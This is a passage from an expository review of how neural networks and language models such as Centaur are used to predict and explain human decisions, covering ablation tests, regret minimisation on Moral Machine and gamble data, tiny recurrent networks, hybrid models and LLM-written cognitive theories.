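Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, because a line saying that the person rejected a tree with level 4 leafiness, got nothing and would have earned 50 points by accepting it still reveals most of the task. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss. On two tasks, a model with no information about trees, gardens or rewards predicted people's choices better than models built for the purpose. This may be partly because the purpose-built models were poor at capturing habits such as perseveration.

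Centaur's developers have said little in public about these criticisms. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response when it published the article. The closest they have come to an answer is in the later Psych-201 study by Binz and colleagues, which has many co-authors, including Zhu. Centaur's improvement over its base model on experiments outside its training data is evidence against simple memorisation of the training experiments. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in many experiments, such as repeating choices.

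Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider programme.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Size had little effect on how well the models predicted the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur.

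They then tested eight of these models on 27 experiments, dividing each transcript into the instructions, the stimuli a person saw, the feedback, and the person's earlier choices. The important new condition kept the layout of every trial but masked the content. For example, a small white triangle might become just a shape, and a number of points became "some points". Masking should hardly have affected a model that relied only on past choices and the layout of the text.

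Their measure is the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survives:

R = (ln k − score with information removed) / (ln k − original score)

The scores are negative log-likelihoods, and k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if the model keeps all of its original advantage over guessing and 0 if it keeps none. Suppose there are two possible responses, so guessing scores 0.69, and a model originally scores 0.45. If its score worsens to 0.49 without the instructions, its advantage falls from 0.24 to 0.20, and R is about 0.84. This is also the average Oh and Gobet found. The last column of the table converts their other results in the same way.

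| What remains in the transcript | R, average | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Everything except instructions | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Choices and layout, with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 | 0.76 |

A negative R means the model did worse than guessing, which happens when its confident predictions are wrong. Oh and Gobet attribute about three quarters of the total loss to the content of stimuli and feedback, and an eighth to the instructions. They therefore agree with Liu and Ding that instructions matter little, but reject the idea that past choices are enough. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks where they had found it, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

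Another test shuffled the earlier trials to see whether their order affected the models' predictions. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the sets of three are unrelated. Shuffling barely changed the predictions, as it should. In a second experiment, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Shuffling changed those predictions a lot. This difference would be unexpected in a model that treated every transcript as a string of habits.

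I find this convincing evidence against the claim that such models ignore the task. But Oh and Gobet did not run the masking test on Centaur itself, though their models were trained on the same data and were about as accurate. Masked text is also unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the collapse. A model trained from the start on masked transcripts might recover part of the loss.

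The models also generalised less well than Centaur's results might suggest. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best base model without that training. Transfer improved with model size and showed no sign of levelling off.

Oh and Gobet still deny that these models are theories of cognition. They write that the models "posit no architecture, commit to no mechanism" and explain nothing about how a person chooses. A model of the human process must use the right information, but different processes can turn the same information into the same prediction, as the two bandit players with different memories showed.

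On this view, the models can provide an estimate of the noise ceiling. If a theory of some task has an error of 0.60 and one of these models has an error of 0.50, at least 0.10 of the theory's error isn't due to human randomness. Psychologists can infer from the gap that they have missed something, and Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a theory. Oh and Gobet trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. The estimate is also only a lower limit on what can be predicted, since a better model might predict more.

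### Testing models on agents with a known mechanism

Nobody can check a model's mechanism against the real one using human data. Hanbo Xie, who co-wrote the earlier criticism of Centaur, avoided this problem in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) by using artificial agents. The rule behind every choice the agents make is known, so one can test whether an accurate predictor responds to a change as the true process would.

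The first task is a bandit with four buttons whose payoffs drift over 200 trials. In the version that matters most here, the agents choose only by reward. Each agent updates its values with the standard learning rule, then presses the highest-valued button with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. Xie trained three kinds of network on 1,000 of these agents and tested them on 250 others. The networks were a GRU (a type of recurrent network), a small transformer, and the Llama model that Centaur is built on, fine-tuned in much the same way as Centaur. The Llama network isn't Centaur, because it had not been trained on Psych-101.

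Xie then kept each agent's choices but replaced its rewards with those of another agent. For example, an agent might have pressed button 3 ten times because it kept giving 70 points. In the altered record, those presses give about 40 points each. If every button started with a value of 50, the true rule now ranks button 3 last and predicts a switch. A network might instead rely on the ten presses in a row, which are good evidence that the button was giving high rewards, and predict an eleventh.

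| Predictor | Original score | Increase after replacing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True generator | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |

Guessing among four buttons scores 1.39, and lower is better, so all three networks predict well. Llama's score is close to the true generator's. When the rewards are wrong, the generator's score rises to 2.42, worse than guessing, because it follows the false rewards and assigns a high probability to the wrong button. Llama's score rises by less than a tenth as much.

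The networks can predict well while responding only weakly to rewards because the choices already contain much of the information. Llama still scored 0.475 when Xie trained it with no rewards in its input. The agents based their decisions only on rewards, so this small loss doesn't mean that rewards had little influence on them.

So even if an accurate model of people barely changes when a researcher removes some information, people may still have relied heavily on that information. The critics' experiments and Oh and Gobet's show what Centaur depends on, but they can't by themselves show what the participants depended on.

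The experiment also supports a point that Orr and colleagues had only asserted. The method that trained Centaur to predict people accurately also trained Llama to predict agents that were not human. The method's success therefore isn't evidence that whatever it predicts has a human mind.

Xie also compared the networks with a simple learning rule fitted to all the agents together. The rule predicted worse than every network, with a score of 0.556. But after the rewards changed, its probabilities moved more like the generator's than the networks' did. Xie measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the generator's changes in probability for each button. If the generator moved 0.9 of its probability from one button to another and a model moved only 0.2, the mismatch would be 0.7. The mismatch averaged 0.407 for the learning rule, 0.539 for Llama,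 and 0.501 and 0.592 for the other networks.

Simpler models are not always more faithful. In the second task, agents searched grids of 25 squares in which neighbouring squares had similar payoffs. Llama predicted better than the learning rule (1.946 against 2.182) and had the smaller mismatch (0.368 against 0.487). The transformer's score rose by only 0.015 when the rewards changed, compared with 1.504 for the generator and 0.715 for Llama.

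The reversal probably occurs because the learning rule is close to the true mechanism in the first task but not in the second, where it can't apply what it learns about one square to the next. In the second task, a model of the correct form, with parameters estimated from each agent's earlier choices, stayed close to the generator on both prediction and response. A model can therefore be both accurate and faithful in its response, but it can also be only one of these, and its prediction score doesn't show which is the case.

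The evidence from artificial agents has limits. Xie trained Llama only once for each condition, and real people's choices may reveal less about their rewards than these agents' choices did. Replacing rewards in a finished record also differs from changing them during play, because a real player would then have made different choices. Despite these limits, the result is a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the inference.

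### Predicting the network from the brain

Neuroscientists can't replace the brain's mechanism with a known one, but they can test the match between a network and a brain in both directions. The usual method, which Linsley and colleagues used, tests only one direction by using regression to predict each neuron's activity from a network's units. It can detect something the neurons do that the network lacks, but not anything extra in the network, because the regression gives unhelpful units a weight near zero.

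Suppose the neurons in a patch of visual cortex respond only to faces, and a network has one unit for faces and another for background texture. The face unit predicts the neurons' responses perfectly, so the network gets a perfect score. In the other direction, the neurons' responses predict the face unit but not the texture unit, so half of the network has no counterpart in the patch.

The neuroscientist Kohitij Kar has run this reverse test on vision networks and found that the networks predict neurons in the visual cortex better than the neurons predict the networks' units. A network can therefore predict the recorded neurons well while doing much processing that those neurons don't share. The responses to backgrounds that Linsley and colleagues found in many accurate networks may be an example.

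Some asymmetry would appear even if the network were a perfect copy of the brain. Electrodes record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the visual cortex, so a network unit that seems to have no counterpart may match a neuron nobody recorded. How well one monkey's neurons predict another's is a useful baseline, since two monkeys presumably see in much the same way and the recordings from both are incomplete.

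Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe the central challenge for large models in brain science as linking their computations to the mechanisms behind neural activity and cognition. The reverse test is a modest step towards that, because it can show where such a link is missing. The brain-scan comparison by Binz and colleagues only used Centaur to predict brain activity, so it doesn't show how much of what happens inside Centaur has a counterpart in a person.

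## Using an opaque model to improve an interpretable one

A psychologist can use a network's predictions without believing that the network works like a mind. The psychologist uses the opaque network to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and in which situations, then revises an interpretable model until it predicts about as well. The interpretable model provides the explanation. This works only if the network's accuracy is close to the noise ceiling and its predictions are right in the cases that prompt a revision.

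### How complete a theory is

In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a theory predicts imperfectly. The theory may miss a relationship between its inputs and people's behaviour, in which case a better equation would help. Or the inputs may contain too little information. If people value the same lottery differently depending on how an experimenter describes it, no equation that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict their valuations perfectly, so the researcher has to measure something new.

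To tell these apart, Drew Fudenberg, Liang and two colleagues proposed a measure called completeness in 2022:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − error of the best predictor)

Suppose a naive guess has an error of 0.25, the theory 0.20 and the best predictor 0.18. The theory removes 0.05 of the naive guess's error, which is only a fifth of the total but 71% of the 0.07 that could be removed using the same inputs. The theory is therefore 71% complete.

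If many people have answered each question, researchers can estimate the best possible error with a lookup table that predicts the usual answer to each question. Most datasets from outside the laboratory have too few answers per question for this, so researchers must use a flexible machine-learning model instead. Liang lists several studies that did so and found economic theories nearly complete, for example in predicting what people think a simple lottery is worth.

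A weak stand-in makes a theory look more complete than it is. If a better network could reduce the error to 0.15, the theory in the example would be only 50% complete. Liang accepts that with more data the machine-learning models might become the more accurate ones.

### Ranking cases by regret

Completeness gives one number for a whole dataset, so it doesn't tell a psychologist where the theory fails. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose a procedure for finding out:

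1. Fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, to a large dataset.
2. Fit the interpretable theory to the same data.
3. Rank the cases by the gap between the two models' predictions.
4. Work out what the cases with the largest gaps have in common, and add it to the theory.
5. Refit the theory and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.

"Regret" refers to errors the theory could have avoided, since another model avoided them. Researchers have long improved theories by studying the theories' errors, but they usually measure those errors against the raw data. In a large dataset, the biggest errors measured this way are often due to noise.

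For example, if seven out of ten people choose the first of two options, the observed rate is 0.7 and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a rate of 0.7 for each of 1,000 such questions. On about 11 of them, three or fewer people will choose the first option by chance, so the theory will seem wrong by at least 0.4. A psychologist who starts with the largest gaps will study these 11 questions before any question on which the theory is really wrong by 0.2.

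A network can do better than the raw rate because it also learns from people's answers to similar questions. Let f be the true rate for a question, g the theory's prediction and n the network's prediction. Then, averaging over questions:

(data − g)² = (f − g)² + noise variance

(n − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

Agrawal and colleagues recommend ranking by the network once the last two terms of the second equation sum to less than the noise variance. Suppose the theory's true squared error is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.021, as it is with ten people per question. If the network's squared error is 0.005 and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, the middle term averages zero. The theory's true squared error then makes up about a third of the squared gap between the theory and the data, and two thirds of the squared gap between the theory and the network.

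Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed it was met when the network predicted held-out data better than the theory did.

### Moral dilemmas

Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The site collected about 40 million decisions, and they used the 15 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

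Their starting theory gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and adds up the values on each side. It penalises a side if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. It has 22 parameters, compared with over 3,000 for their network. The theory predicted better than the network in small samples but worse in large ones.

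The largest gap between the theory and the raw data came from a dilemma in which the car could stay on course and kill four people or swerve and kill a dog and three cats. The data showed that 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, so Agrawal and colleagues dismissed the figure as noise. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, because the standard error with 649 participants is less than 2 percentage points. The website probably displayed or recorded the dilemma incorrectly.

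The largest gaps between the theory and the network revealed a mistake in the theory. In these dilemmas, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The theory's two penalties outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one dilemma, it predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours people over animals whatever the other circumstances. Another group of large gaps led them to add a rule that favours the young over the old.

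After four rounds of revision, the theory's accuracy on held-out dilemmas had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The improvement is small because the original theory had already achieved about 96% of the network's gain in accuracy over a coin flip. A theory can therefore predict almost as well as the network and still lack a principle as basic as preferring people to animals.

Later rounds suggested subtler effects, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. When choosing between a person and a dog, participants saved the person less often, by 11% to 28%, if that person was a criminal. They were also more forgiving of children who crossed illegally without an adult than with one, although one of the four predicted differences was not significant. When there was no signal, participants treated crossing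 as halfway between legal and illegal if the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as illegal if it was heading for a man or a large person. All eight predictions about this third effect held.

### Gambles and mixtures of theories

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) applied a related method to choices between gambles, analysing 9,831 choice problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems. The largest dataset before that had fewer than 300 problems.

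Expected utility theory says that people value a gamble by multiplying the subjective value u of each outcome x by its probability p and adding up the results:

V = u(x1)·p1 + u(x2)·p2 + …

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight. Theorists have proposed many formulas for these curves. Peterson and colleagues instead kept the form of each theory and had a neural network learn the best curves from the data. If even the best curves predict poorly, the form of the theory is wrong, and another formula for u won't help.

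They then relaxed the constraints step by step. A network that had to value each gamble separately, but could combine its outcomes and probabilities in any way, predicted choices better than prospect theory. An unconstrained network, which could also take the other gamble into account, brought an even larger improvement. So how much people value a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with.

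| Model | Problems in which it favours the same gamble as most people |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Peterson and colleagues tested which parts of the context matter by letting the subjective values depend on different information. Adding the other outcomes of the same gamble hardly helped, but adding the outcomes of both gambles helped a great deal. Letting the probabilities of the two gambles interact as well helped a little more.

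They also looked for the problems in which classic theory and the unconstrained network differed most. In some, one gamble was better in every outcome, and others set a likely loss against high uncertainty. This led them to the mixture of theories in the last row of the table. It has one utility curve that treats gains and losses alike and another that gives losses more weight. It also has one probability curve that leaves probabilities unchanged and another that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead gives the worse gamble a fixed probability of being chosen.

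Under the first utility curve, an even chance of winning or losing $10 might be worth 0. If the second curve doubles losses, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 under that curve. The weight the model gives the second curve depends on the alternative, so the gamble's value does too. It is worth −1.5 if the weight is 0.3 and −4 if the weight is 0.8.

The mixture had about the same squared error on new problems as the unconstrained network and needed less data to reach it. Reichman and colleagues describe the mixture as a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context. The commentary *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) presents the finding as an example of how focusing on prediction can help researchers understand cognitive processes.

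The result also qualifies the earlier finding that theories of risky choice are nearly complete. With small datasets, theories designed by people predicted better than the networks, and the networks' advantage appeared only with more data. As in the memory-test example, a small sample can hide a real effect because the effect can't be estimated accurately enough to improve predictions.

The mixture of theories is not fully interpretable, because networks still select the curves. Peterson and colleagues could say only that the largest outcome, the smallest outcome and how much the outcomes vary best predict which utility curve the networks select. The model also describes what people choose, but not the steps by which they decide.

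Most of these results are also hard to interpret because they concern the proportion of people who chose each gamble. A mixture might fit those proportions because each person switches between strategies, or because different people consistently use different ones. *To each their own theory* (2023) found that almost every theory it evaluated fit some people best, though the mixture of theories explained the most overall. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to individuals, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. Differences between people therefore probably don't account for all of the mixture's advantage.

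### What the gamble data contain

The participants in this dataset took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained on these participants' choices could predict the choices of people in a laboratory, and whether networks trained on laboratory choices could predict the online ones. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out problems, multiplied by 100.

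| Network trained on | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Laboratory choices, with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Each network predicts the kind of data it was trained on much better. The online dataset is far larger, so the network trained on it should have done well on the laboratory problems if people behaved the same way in both settings.

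The two networks' predictions differed most consistently for problems in which one gamble was clearly better. Online participants chose the better gamble less reliably, as if some of them were guessing. For example, if laboratory participants chose it 95% of the time and a fifth of online participants guessed, the online rate would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. When Thomas and colleagues added guessing and other random errors to the laboratory network's predictions, this accounted for more than half of the discrepancy. Few problems appeared in both datasets, so they could not compare the two groups directly, and their conclusion depends on the networks' predictions being accurate.

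The criticism applies particularly to the mixture of theories' fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble, which may partly measure how many online participants weren't paying attention. The unconstrained network was right to predict those choices, since they occurred regularly. But a psychologist who adds every predictable pattern to a theory of decision-making can end up including the effects of inattention during an online experiment. The evidence that context matters is less vulnerable to this criticism, because random guessing alone would not make the value people assign to a gamble depend on the alternative.

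### Planning in four-in-a-row

In a game with enough possible positions, most never occur twice, so a researcher can't calculate a choice rate for them. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) studied such a game in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, using 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million users of a mobile app. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row.

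Their cognitive model scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a space for the fourth. It searches ahead from the most promising moves and discards the rest. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might. The same group had tested and refined it in earlier work.

To estimate the noise ceiling, Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 networks of increasing size until making them larger no longer helped much. The largest predicted 41.7% of moves, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.87. The cognitive model predicted 34.9% and scored 2.17. It had favoured the wrong move in 2.7 million test positions, but many of its worst errors involved human blunders that the network couldn't predict either. The researchers therefore looked at the positions in which the network and the model disagreed most, and tried three changes:

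- They let the model favour corners on the first move, because many players start there for no strategic reason. This improved its predictions very slightly.
- They gave extra weight to blocking an immediate threat. The original model sometimes discarded a necessary defensive move because an attacking move elsewhere scored higher. This was the most successful change.
- They gave value to patterns that look promising but have no room for a fourth piece. The model now handled the positions that had suggested this idea, but its overall predictions became slightly worse.

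The best version reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.03, about a tenth of the original gap of 0.30. The comparison with the network identified a mistake that would have been very hard to find otherwise, but most of the predictable behaviour remained unexplained. As the failure of the third change illustrates, a large gap between a model and a network identifies a position the model gets wrong, but the researcher still has to guess why.

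### Automating the revisions

In these studies, people inspected the gaps and thought of the changes. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model do this instead. They used Centaur as the flexible model, so they did not have to train a new network.

In their task, participants chose which of two fictitious products was better, based on whether each of four experts had approved or rejected them. Participants knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60% to 90%. The procedure started from one of three simple strategies written as code. A program fitted the strategy to each participant and picked out the choices to which Centaur had given a noticeably higher probability than the strategy had. It sent these choices and the code to the language model Qwen3-32B, which returned a revised strategy. The program repeated this five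 times.

Binz and colleagues scored the results with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total negative log-likelihood plus two points for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 72.5. The revised strategies averaged 80.7 over 30 runs, and the best scored 71.7.

One of the best discovered strategies gives extra weight to the most reliable expert. Suppose only the 90% expert approves of product A, while the 80% and 70% experts approve of product B. Someone who follows the best expert chooses A, and someone who adds up the reliabilities chooses B, by 1.5 to 0.9. The strategy can behave like either person or somewhere in between, depending on how much extra weight it gives the best expert. The idea appeared independently in several runs, and a psychologist can easily understand it.

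Binz and colleagues conclude that the method finds interpretable models at the noise ceiling, but their scores don't quite establish this. If a readable strategy beats Centaur, either Centaur was below the ceiling or the strategy fitted some of the noise. The second is possible because the paper describes no separate test on new participants, and the AIC penalises a strategy's parameters but not the selection of the best of 30 runs.

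The program also still selects some choices that are only noise. Suppose a participant is equally likely to choose product A or B, the strategy correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, and Centaur wrongly gives B a probability of 0.6. Whenever the participant chooses B, Centaur will have predicted that choice better than the strategy did, so the program sends it to the language model as an error to correct. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two models' predictions regardless of what the participant chose.

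### Testing the flexible model

Kuperwajs and colleagues had good evidence that their networks were near a ceiling in predicting people's moves, because larger networks hardly did better. But this ceiling applies only to models with the same input. The researchers gave the networks only the current board, to make the comparison with the cognitive model fair. In chess, the clock and the earlier moves help a model predict what people will play. A theory of four-in-a-row could therefore predict moves as well as the network does and still miss the effects of a player's plans.

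For models like Centaur, the evidence of a ceiling comes only from familiar experiments, where Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly mattered. They acknowledge that this could also reflect a limit of the shared training method. Their results still support using Centaur for the product task, since its training data included other participants in the same experiment. The results give little support for using it to revise a theory of a new task, where not having to collect a large dataset would be most useful.

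Even a network that predicts well on average may be wrong about the cases at the top of the list. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this by looking at similar dilemmas, which works if the dataset contains enough of them. A more serious problem is that when the network and the theory make the same mistake, the gap between them is zero, so the method never flags the case.

Agrawal and colleagues' condition doesn't rule this out. If n equals g, the last two terms of their second equation add up to −(f − g)², which is always less than the noise variance. Shared mistakes are especially likely if researchers train a network first on a theory's predictions and then on human choices. Bourgin and colleagues developed this technique to make networks useful with small datasets. It can improve prediction, but it makes the network a less independent check on that theory.

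New experiments provide a better check, because a prediction about new participants can succeed or fail regardless of how the researcher arrived at it. The choice of participants matters, though. Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings with 1,000 new problems and a new group of people, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect a habit that both groups shared. Agrawal and colleagues recruited their new participants from Mechanical Turk, whereas the original data came from visitors to the Moral Machine website, so their three effects are less likely to be peculiar to one source of data.

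## Single models built to be both accurate and interpretable

Regret minimisation needs two models, one to predict and one to explain. Some researchers instead try to build one model that does both by restricting it before they fit it. Gao and colleagues did this with weight-sparse transformers. Researchers may also limit a network's size, let a network replace only one part of a cognitive model, require the theory to be a short program, or allow only operations that psychologists already use in theories of memory.

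### Networks with one to four units

A recurrent network with only one unit stores its whole memory as a single number, which a person can plot. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted such networks to individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In the simplest task, reversal learning, one option gives a reward more often than the other until the two swap without warning.

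These networks have little memory, but a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a typical cognitive model of these tasks. These parameters let each unit respond to a reward in a more complicated way than the classic learning rule allows.

To read the rule that a network has learned, Ji-An and colleagues plot how much its preference changes on each trial against the preference it started with. They measure preference as a logit:

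L = ln [P(left) / P(right)]

L is 0 when the two options are equally likely and positive when the left one is more likely. If each reward for pressing left moves L 30% of the way towards 3, the change in L is 0.3 × (3 − L), which is 1.8 when L is −3, 0.9 when L is 0 and 0 when L is 3. Plotted against L, this change is a straight line that slopes downwards and crosses zero at 3. The line's steepness is the learning rate, and the crossing point is the preference the player would settle on if pressing left were always rewarded. Pressing left without a reward gives a second line, and pressing right gives two more.

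Different strategies produce different plots. A player who knows that exactly one option is good and updates by Bayes' rule learns as much from an unrewarded left press as from a rewarded right press, so the lines for these two events coincide. If this player is already confident, one surprising reward hardly changes their preference, whereas under the simple learning rule surprising rewards change it the most.

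The network fitted to one monkey mostly resembled the simple learning rule. Surprising rewards changed the preference a lot, and unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference. But the lines were curved, which means the learning rate depended on how strong the preference already was. None of the more than 30 classical models in the comparison had this feature.

Plotting a two-unit network requires a map, with an arrow at each point showing where the two numbers move next. In the monkey's network, an unrewarded choice moved the value of the chosen option towards the value of the other option. For example, if left was worth 0.8 and right 0.4, an unrewarded left press moved the value of left towards 0.4, whereas the usual models move it towards 0. Ji-An and colleagues added this effect to the ordinary learning rule, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

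In the animal tasks, the best small networks predicted choices about as well as larger networks and better than every classical model, though sometimes only modestly. When Ji-An and colleagues fitted networks to artificial players with known rules, the best network had as many units as the true rule had changing variables, which is some evidence that the method doesn't add structure that isn't there.

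The plots can also show how much a skilled network's strategy differs from an animal's. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network only to earn rewards in a two-stage task, where each action usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. Earlier work had concluded that such a network plans with a model of these transitions, but this network's plot looked more like a Bayesian player's and unlike the animals' plots.

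The approach is harder to apply to people because the small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the cognitive models, and the people in these datasets had done only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to match the large network's probabilities. The best small networks for people had 5 to 20 units, but even those with two to four beat cognitive models with the same number of changing variables.

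Larger networks, such as those with 20 units, are impossible to plot, so Ji-An and colleagues use linear regression to summarise how each preference depends on the others. The regression can show that one option's value drifts towards another's, but it would miss a curve like the one in the monkey's plot. The plots are therefore most informative for animals doing simple tasks.

### Replacing one part of a cognitive model

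A hybrid model keeps the overall structure of a cognitive model but uses a neural network for some of its parts. In a 2023 study of a four-armed bandit task, Eckstein and colleagues built a series of hybrids between the classic model and the more flexible network that outperformed it. Comparing the hybrids' scores shows which kinds of flexibility improve the network's predictions.

The first hybrid replaces only the learning rule. A small network takes the chosen option's current value and the latest reward, and outputs the change in value. Because the network has only two inputs and one output, a psychologist can plot the entire rule as a set of curves. For options with a high value, the curves resembled the classic rule, except that differences among very large or very small rewards had less effect. For options with a low value, the value stayed the same whatever the reward.

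This change improved predictions only slightly. The odd result for low values may come from fitting a single curve to two groups of participants, in which case the curve may not describe either group. Eckstein and colleagues point out that inattentive participants would ignore rewards and also collect fewer of them, so most of the data at the low end would come from them and most of the data at the high end would come from attentive participants.

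Predictions improved when the network received the values of all four options, and improved again when it had its own memory. Eckstein and colleagues also built models that used only people's past choices, not their rewards. The most flexible of these predicted choices better than the most flexible model based on rewards alone. Adding reward-based and choice-based scores gave a much better fit than either kind alone, while letting rewards and past choices interact generally brought no further improvement. This suggests that people learn from rewards and repeat old choices through separate processes. However, the most flexible models were still improving with more data at the largest sample size, so the dataset may have been too small to reveal an interaction.

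A hybrid is easy to interpret only where its networks have few inputs. When a network has its own memory, a psychologist can see from the scores that the memory helps, but it is hard to work out what the memory contains.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, applied the method to a large set of human choices and found that successful models needed separate, flexible memories that could keep a detailed record of the past. Eckstein and colleagues say this calls into question all models that gradually update a single expected reward for each option, including the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* fitted hybrids to people and other primates, and the most accurate had a network for updating values that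 received additional information about the context.

### Theories written as programs

A language model can write a cognitive theory as computer code, which other software can then fit and score. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) evolved such programs by having a language model repeatedly modify the ones that had scored best so far. The resulting programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made models for each of three species.

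In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method called GeCCo. They gave a language model a description of the task, some participants' data and a code template, and asked it for three different theories. They fitted each theory to other participants' data, then showed the language model the best one so far and asked for three more. After ten rounds, they tested the best theory on a third group of participants.

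They scored the theories with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the same as the AIC except that it adds ln n points for each parameter instead of two, where n is the number of choices. The table gives average scores per participant, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Best published model | Best GeCCo program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options described by four features | 52.0 | 39.4 |
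| Two-armed bandit that also reveals the unchosen reward | 85.2 | 78.0 |
| Two-step planning | 437.4 | 432.5 |
| Learning with a light or heavy memory load | 275.2 | 267.3 |

The difference in the planning task wasn't statistically significant.

The program for the first task is easy to follow. Each feature has a stated reliability, which the program multiplies by a discount that compounds with each step down the list. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and option A has only the first feature while option B has the other three. With a discount factor of 1, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9. With a factor of 0.3, the last three features total about 0.32, so A wins. A factor of 1.15 makes all four weights almost equal. One parameter covers three strategies that psychologists usually treat as separate: adding up the evidence, following the best feature, and counting features.

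Most of this program's advantage probably comes from its simplicity. The BIC doubles its average negative log-likelihood of 15.08, which makes up about 30 of its 39.4 points and leaves about 9 for parameters. If it has two parameters, the discount factor and a sensitivity, each adds about 4.6 points. The published model uses four weights in place of the single discount factor, and three extra parameters would add about 14 points, slightly more than the gap between the models. The program may therefore predict no better, but a shorter theory that predicts equally well is still an improvement.

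A readable program can easily be wrong about the mechanism. In the memory-load task, people learn faster when they have three associations to remember than when they have six. The published model explains this by assuming that people rely less on working memory under a heavy load. GeCCo's program instead changes the rate of gradual learning from rewards. Both reproduce the main pattern, and the modest difference in their scores is weak evidence about which one describes people. Rmus and colleagues treat the program as a reason to re-examine where the effect of load comes from.

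In GeCCo, a program can also get a good score by mistake, because the generated code calculates its own likelihood. If a faulty program gave each of two buttons a probability of 0.9, it would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.11 on every trial without predicting anything. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which compares GeCCo with a rival method called DisCo, therefore checks that a program's probabilities agree with its likelihood. It excludes from the score comparison any run whose final program breaks its rules.

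### The price of a readable program

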